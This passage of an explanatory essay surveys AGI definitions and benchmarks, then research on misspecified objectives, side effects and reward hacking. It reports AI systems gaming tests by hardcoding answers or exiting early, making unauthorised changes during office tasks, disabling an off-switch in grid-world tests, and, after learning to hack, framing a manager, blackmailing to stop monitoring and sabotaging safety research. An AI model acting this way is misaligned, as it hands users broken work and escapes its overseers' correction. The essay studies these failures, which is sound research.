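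Neither figure describes the system well. The 57% doesn't reflect how serious one weakness is, since an employee who retained nothing from one day to the next could not be trained for most jobs. The 0 doesn't account for software that can help, such as by saving notes and giving them back to the model later. Equal weights are also a choice, and someone hiring an accountant would care more about arithmetic than rhythm.

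These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, and newer models are better at some of the abilities. One item under memory retrieval is avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up answers that a model presents as fact. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This is a big improvement, but 51% is still a poor result.

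### How long a task AI can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the professionals.

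METR (2026) gives the formula for any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. Those estimates imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, and putting $p=0.99$ into the formula then gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. This last figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure accurately. But it shows how much the length of task a system can do depends on how often it is allowed to fail.

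Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of the tasks that take an engineer five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

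Statisticians have found other reasons to treat the time horizons with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR times only the people who succeed. Including failed human attempts raises the AI horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

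The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since an employee who already knew the project would be quicker. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

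METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than humans. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

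OpenAI's internal data suggests a similar gap. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up its own research. Citing that report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with extrapolations of METR's chart. One extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own real work and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, as Naam acknowledges. If a quarter of the jobs that employees assign are impossible or too vague for anyone to do, no system can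 reach 80% on them. Even so, a company deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a real task should trust the 46% more than the 26.7 hours.

### Paid work

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. AI would reach human level when machines could do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. This test is harder than Turing's to pass by talking well. But it leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up a child, and a large collection of specialized machines could in principle pass it without any of them being generally intelligent.

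Nobody has run the whole test, but the Remote Labor Index covers a small part of it, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A second professional would not always match the first one's work either, so the human-level score is probably below 100%, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near as low as 15.8%.

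Epoch AI, a research institute, came closer to Nilsson's idea by giving six models real tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's work is a tiny sample of the economy, but it is mostly research and writing at a computer, which should suit language models better than most jobs.

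### The argument that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Johnson's summary, they define general intelligence as competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each.

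They argue largely by rejecting requirements for general intelligence that no person meets. We regard individual humans as generally intelligent even though they make mistakes, can't do every task, and rarely make revolutionary discoveries. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

They then assess the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which almost no humans achieve. They argue that the best models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we would recognize general intelligence in a person by the same evidence.

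They also answer several objections. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. Some critics call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems. This objection has weakened since February. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by an internal model, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The model had no published solution to copy.

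The tiers are the weakest part of the argument. We can infer a lot from a person's olympiad medal because human abilities tend to go together, and anyone who can win one can also remember what happened yesterday. That inference can fail for a machine, as GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory storage show. Chen and colleagues could rightly reply that a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent, but that person could not do what people typically do. The reply is therefore a better reason to call a machine "intelligent" than to call it "human-level".

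People also disagree about what the term is for. The four professors argue that companies' standards, such as perfect reliability, concern profit and not intelligence. That is reasonable if the question is what kind of mind a language model has. But someone who wants to know whether AI can replace an engineer, or safely work unsupervised, needs to know how reliable it is, whatever we call it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

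The dispute became much more public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

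AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test. It compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and observed that none of them is generally accepted. For some, including Turing's, it could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on newer tests varied widely:

- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems
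- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, with the use of tools
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

The comparison also included ten very different tasks listed by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society warned that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence that one system has them all. In the case of the Navier–Stokes result, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it.

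Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. The foundation behind the test first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median for the people who finished that level. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

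Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The two harnesses handled the model's memory differently. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

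OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. After every move, the official harness discarded the reasoning behind it, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra, which scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best score in the standard harness.

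The standard harness is better for comparing models. As TNW pointed out, many news stories wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored under the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, which is still a large improvement. The 99.9% is a better measure of what the whole system can do, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and Astra also retains its earlier reasoning when customers use it with these features.

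By that measure, Astra is at or above human level at this kind of task. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Even the lower score may be higher than a typical person's, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so that would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

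ARC Prize said it was "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures adaptability and leaves out many other parts of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definition because "economically valuable work" leaves out abilities such as ethical judgement and care. She concluded that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. But several definitions are clear enough to apply, although they give different answers.

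### Which definitions current systems meet

The verdicts below are for the best public systems in December 2026. "Unclear" means the definition is too vague to apply or the evidence is too thin.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, five minutes | Met | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| Expert tier of Chen and colleagues | Met | Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving |
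| Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Met | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, with its memory preserved |
| Half of self-contained software tasks that take an expert a working day | Met | Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with wide error bars |
| "Emerging" AGI on Google DeepMind's scale | Met | The team gave this rating to the chatbots of 2023 |
| "Competent" AGI on the same scale | Unclear | No agreed list of tasks, and very uneven results |
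| Legg's minimal AGI | Unclear | Nobody has tested the full range of things people can typically do |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Unclear | Nobody can calculate it, and it sets no human threshold |
| All ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* | Unclear | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with 0 for memory storage |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not met | No model met Epoch's standard for employees |
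| OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" | Not met | Fable 5 matched professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects |
| At least human-level at every mental skill | Not met | Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |
| Aguirre's ten experts in one | Not met | This is stricter than matching people at every skill |

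## How an AI damages what its objective leaves out

An AI could meet any of these definitions and still damage things that its objective doesn't include. For example, Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that breaks a vase to save time.

Let $a$ be how well the robot cleans and $b$ the condition of everything else in the room. People value both, but the objective is just

$$R(a,b)=a.$$

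Since $b$ has no effect on $R$, the robot will give up any amount of $b$ for any gain in $a$. It would break the vase, or even flood the building, to save half a second.

If the designer subtracts points for breaking the vase, the robot might still short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident. Amodei and colleagues think the designer really wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also suggest that side effects will be harmful on average, because our surroundings are already fairly good by our standards and a random change is more likely to make them worse than better.

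### Why a stronger optimiser can do worse

The robot's objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when pursuing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than before. In its model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. The attributes share limited resources, so once all the resources are in use, the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

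Here is a small example with two attributes. People's true value is

$$U=\sqrt a+\sqrt b,\qquad a+b\le 100,$$

where the square roots mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only $a$. The world starts with $a=b=25$, which leaves 50 units of resources idle.

| Stage | $a$ (proxy score) | $b$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Half the idle resources in use | 50 | 25 | 12.1 |
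| All the idle resources in use | 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| The AI takes from $b$ | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| The AI takes more | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| Highest possible proxy score | 100 | 0 | 10 |

At first the AI uses idle resources and people benefit. Once $a$ reaches 75, the AI can raise it further only by taking from $b$, and from then on the true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The damage also speeds up, and losing the last four units of $b$ harms people about as much as losing the 21 before them.

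A weak optimiser that can't raise $a$ past 75 leaves people with a true value of 13.7, while one strong enough to find the highest proxy score leaves them with 10. Even an optimiser that only raised $a$ from 25 to 26 would do better than the strongest one. Anyone who tested only the weaker systems would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together, and might reasonably have concluded that the proxy was fine.

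Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the world in their model settles into a final state, this draining leaves every uncounted attribute at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. Let $C(s)\le 0$ mean that a state of the world $s$ is possible, and let $U(s)$ be its true value. The conditions are:

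- For every number $u$, the set $\{s: C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$ is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.
- At least one uncounted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on $u$.

When both conditions hold, fully optimising any fixed and incomplete proxy lowers the true value to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. Compactness is also necessary, because without it an AI could maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this loss. The model also assumes that more of every attribute is better, that nobody changes the proxy, and that the AI continues until the score can go no higher.

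The usual reason for compactness is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\Big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the value people get from spending one more unit of resources on it. If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, then (given two technical conditions) the sets are compact. That seems true of most things people value, since a second house is worth less to its owner than the first.

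The worked example shows $b$ being drained but not the arbitrarily large loss, because $b$ can't fall below 0 and having none of it harms people only so much. If $b$ is instead something people can't do without, such as breathable air, we can replace the square roots with base-10 logarithms. The true value then starts at 2.8, rises to 3.3 when $a$ is 75, falls to 0 when $b$ is 0.01, and keeps falling without limit as $b$ approaches 0. The harm an incomplete objective can do therefore depends on whether having plenty of what it includes can make up for having none of what it omits.

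Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a website that recommends content. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy included only two of these. Whichever two they chose, the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

Counting every attribute doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weights can be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for a stepping stone as well as the full reward for the final goal. The agent can collect a twentieth of the full reward at every step by staying on the stepping stone, but if it reaches the goal, it must then spend a very long time elsewhere. It therefore never leaves the stepping stone.

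### Goodhart's law

Economists and policy-makers know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The law is not always true, and researchers have tried to work out when it is. Write the measure as the true goal plus an error:

$$M=G+\xi.$$

Selecting hard for a high $M$ picks out cases where the goal $G$ is high, the error $\xi$ is high, or both. The balance depends on which has the heavier tail, meaning that it produces more extreme values. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimisation continues to help if the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

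Suppose 10,000 people sit an exam, and ten of them have stolen the answers and score 100. Only two honest candidates know enough to score 100. A college that admits the top 1,000 gets a good class with 1% cheats, while a college that admits only people with perfect scores gets 83% cheats. The pickier college does worse because the largest errors in the scores, which come from cheating, are bigger than any difference in knowledge between honest candidates.

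Earlier formal work assumed that the error in a measure was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that a link between the two doesn't change the kind of effect optimisation has when neither has a heavy tail, and they constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimisation does harm. For AI, the practical question is whether the measure has a loophole that earns more points than honest work, such as a way for a program to mark its own exam.

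### Penalties for side effects

If the AI in the worked example had to leave $b$ alone, it would stop at $a=75$ and people would keep the 13.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in general, any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the uncounted attributes stay constant and the proxy values the counted ones as people do. But it is hard to tell an AI to leave alone a large number of things that nobody has listed.

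One approach is to subtract a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $a_t$ is now the agent's action, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A suitable $\beta$ lets an agent break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, but makes it walk round a vase.

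It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring an agent's side effects. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent all irreversible change, including change that other people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested that baseline with an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once.

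For the distance $d$ they propose relative reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\rho(x,y)=\max_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{\,n}\big],$$

where $n$ counts the steps a plan needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\delta$ is a discount that makes distant states count as less reachable. The penalty for being in state $s$ instead of the baseline $s'$ is the average loss of reachability over all $K$ possible states $z$:

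$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z}\max\big\{0,\ \rho(s',z)-\rho(s,z)\big\}.$$

A simpler measure, which penalizes the agent only if it can't get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these, though not very well. If the states of a room differ only in which vases are broken, and there is no discount, breaking one vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent that has broken nine has hardly any reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, but that brings back some of the work of specifying what people want.

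Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure something slightly different. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,x)=R(s,x)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,x)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,x)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect on extra goal $i$ after taking action $x$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra goals can be random. A broken vase or an injured worker makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve what people care about too. In one test, five random goals were enough.

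Turner and colleagues compared several designs in tiny grid worlds. The version of relative reachability they tested used the do-nothing-at-all baseline.

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one-step comparison | Attainable utility with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't wedge a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't bump into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
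| Don't disable the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Don't put the rescued vase back | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Don't block a passing pallet | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Penalties for side effects can fail to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Relative reachability penalises only losses, and an agent that avoids being switched off has lost nothing. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in ability, but this still fails if it compares outcomes only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately hardly changes the agent's measured ability. With the experiment's settings, the penalty before scaling is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Looking several steps ahead fixes this, but the agent then needs a good model of its actions' effects.

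Too strong a penalty makes the agent useless. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced the agent's prospects on every extra goal to zero. The net reward for finishing was therefore $1-\lambda$, and the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. Penalising gains in ability also discourages some good work, such as building a bridge, because it makes many other goals easier to achieve.

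Both methods have trouble outside grid worlds. Relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible for a real office. "Doing nothing" may not be safe either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty when the comparison is with a crash. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the attainable utility idea more practical by allowing any scoring function in place of the $Q_i$ and adjusting $\lambda$ during use, with a guaranteed limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful for frequent, small accidents but much less reassuring about a single disaster.

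### Side effects of language model agents

Tests of language models have found side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any others the model made. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the company's internal ticket about the outage.

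The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A test that checked only for success would have missed the changes in those successful runs. More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. The models picked one without asking in 38.8% of these cases, despite an instruction to ask. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

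These numbers measure disobedience rather than damage. An extra comment on a ticket is usually harmless and sometimes welcome, and only about half of the violations were visible to anyone outside the organisation. But skill at the task did not reliably predict restraint. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), yet DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which studies coding agents that can delete files and weaken access controls, calls this kind of result "harmful success" and notes that the apparent success may stop users from looking for the harm.

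### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent usually has to make a set of automatic tests pass. It can do so by writing a working program, but also by writing the expected answers into the program or making it exit before any test has run.

Researchers have several ways to measure this:

- Hidden tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an entire operating system kernel. Every leading agent passed nearly all the tests it could see, which checked each feature separately. The agents did worse on hidden tests that used the same features together, and the gap was larger for smaller models.
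- Impossible tasks. A benchmark called ImpossibleBench changes the tests so that no honest program can pass them, and any pass is therefore a hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cites rates of up to 76% on its realistic tasks.
- Planted loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models exploited these in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero).
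- Reading the agent's work. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at standard programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, according to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous.

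The rates can't be compared directly, because some tests are impossible to pass honestly and others are fairly easy to pass that way. Difficulty seems to have a large effect on how often models cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems the best models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out, and Rogero notes that models that don't hack standard tasks may hack harder versions.

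Hacking also makes it harder to know how capable a system is. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.

Ignorance of what users want doesn't explain all of this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated even though they disavowed cheating strategies when asked and showed awareness that their behaviour went against the user's intentions. Telling the model not to cheat didn't help much either. In a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, the model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had likely intended.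 The differences between prompts may be noise.

Training can make hacking a habit because it reinforces a high-scoring exploit just as it would a good answer. *Countdown-Code* found that when a model picked up a tendency to hack before reinforcement learning, that tendency could grow to catastrophic levels during reinforcement learning and carry over to new kinds of task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a similar spread among 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of them, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models also used the others more often, whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models did so only when asked.

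### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards can affect behaviour unrelated to tests (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). "Emergent misalignment" means broad bad behaviour that develops from narrow training.

The researchers first taught the model about certain hacks, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on made-up documents about them. They then trained it with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the hacks worked, and tested it on unrelated tasks. According to Rogero, models that had learned to hack were much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Ordinary training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex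 tasks.

Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so other groups have tried to reproduce the result with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming-contest problems that had three working hacks. They told the models about the hacks and asked them not to use any, but all four learned to hack under most training settings.

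The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. Olmo 7B, a small model that had learned about the hacks from documents, framed a manager in 65% of trials in one training run and 39% in another. Its misalignment rate in the worse run averaged 12.8% across six tests, but about 2.4% without the trading test. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misalignment when its instructions described the hacks, and it didn't learn to hack from documents alone.

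In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests until it hacked them nearly 100% of the time. They then scored it on ten measures of misalignment, including the trading test and one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. The five models that had learned to hack averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale where higher is worse, clearly above models trained on the same problems without the loopholes. The study used only one base model and one training environment, so it is better evidence that the spread can happen than that it usually does.

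Closing the loopholes is the most direct remedy, and it worked here. A more surprising remedy is inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. With this treatment, Jose and Stastny's models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to. Anthropic had also found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the measures it tried. A likely explanation is that human text links cheating with generally bad character, so learning to cheat against instructions makes a model more like a bad character. Giving it permission to cheat would prevent this.

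Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation, although they agreed in a later discussion that their low rates and wide error bars made the results hard to interpret. An inoculated model still hacks, so its users still get programs that don't work.

Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A developer who only asked the model about its views would have thought the documents had worked.

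### Which of the theorem's conditions hold for language models

Some kinds of training use a more incomplete proxy than others. Automatic tests reward a program only for passing, so they fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model closely. Human feedback leaves out less, because a person rating an answer can mark it down for being rude, dangerous or dishonest even if nobody listed those faults beforehand. But people can't mark down damage they don't notice, and their ratings can reward things by accident. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using a reward that happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then began mentioning them excessively. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that such failures are more than separate bugs, partly because large models can reason about how they are being evaluated.

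The theorem also assumes that the AI optimises its proxy to the end, but developers don't let it. A model that has learned from human text starts out with many human habits, including some that the later reward leaves out, and reward training stops after a limited number of steps. Developers can also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which is like an impact penalty applied to changes in the model instead of changes in the world. In the worked example, these limits would be like stopping somewhere short of $a=100$. They do protect against the damage, but nobody knows where the peak is, and most of Golechha and colleagues' models learned to hack even with such a penalty.

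Developers can also change the proxy, patching loopholes and adjusting rewards when they find problems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much this can help. At $a=75$ and $b=25$, one more unit of resources is worth about 0.06 to people if it goes to $a$ and 0.10 if it goes to $b$. If people switch the proxy to $b$, the AI moves resources back, and the true value rises to its maximum of 14.1 at $a=b=50$. People then have to intervene again before the AI drains $a$. The improvement is guaranteed only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People also have to see what is happening, and "harmful success" makes that harder.

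The assumption about shared resources fits only some of the evidence. Writing a program that works takes more effort than passing the visible tests, so an agent that does just enough to pass them saves effort at the expense of a working program. But an agent gains nothing on its task by adding an unwanted comment to a ticket, and a trading assistant doesn't get better at passing coding tests by framing a colleague. The first looks more like an error of judgement, and the second more like bad habits spreading. Impact penalties might catch both, but a more complete list of what people value would not necessarily prevent them.

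The remaining condition, that something the objective leaves out can fall very low, depends mostly on what people connect the AI to. An assistant that can only draft emails for a person to send can't push anything very low, however bad its objective. The theorem doesn't address whether a more powerful AI would push something very low knowing that people would object, because the AI in the model responds only to its score.

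## Whether understanding human wishes prevents harm

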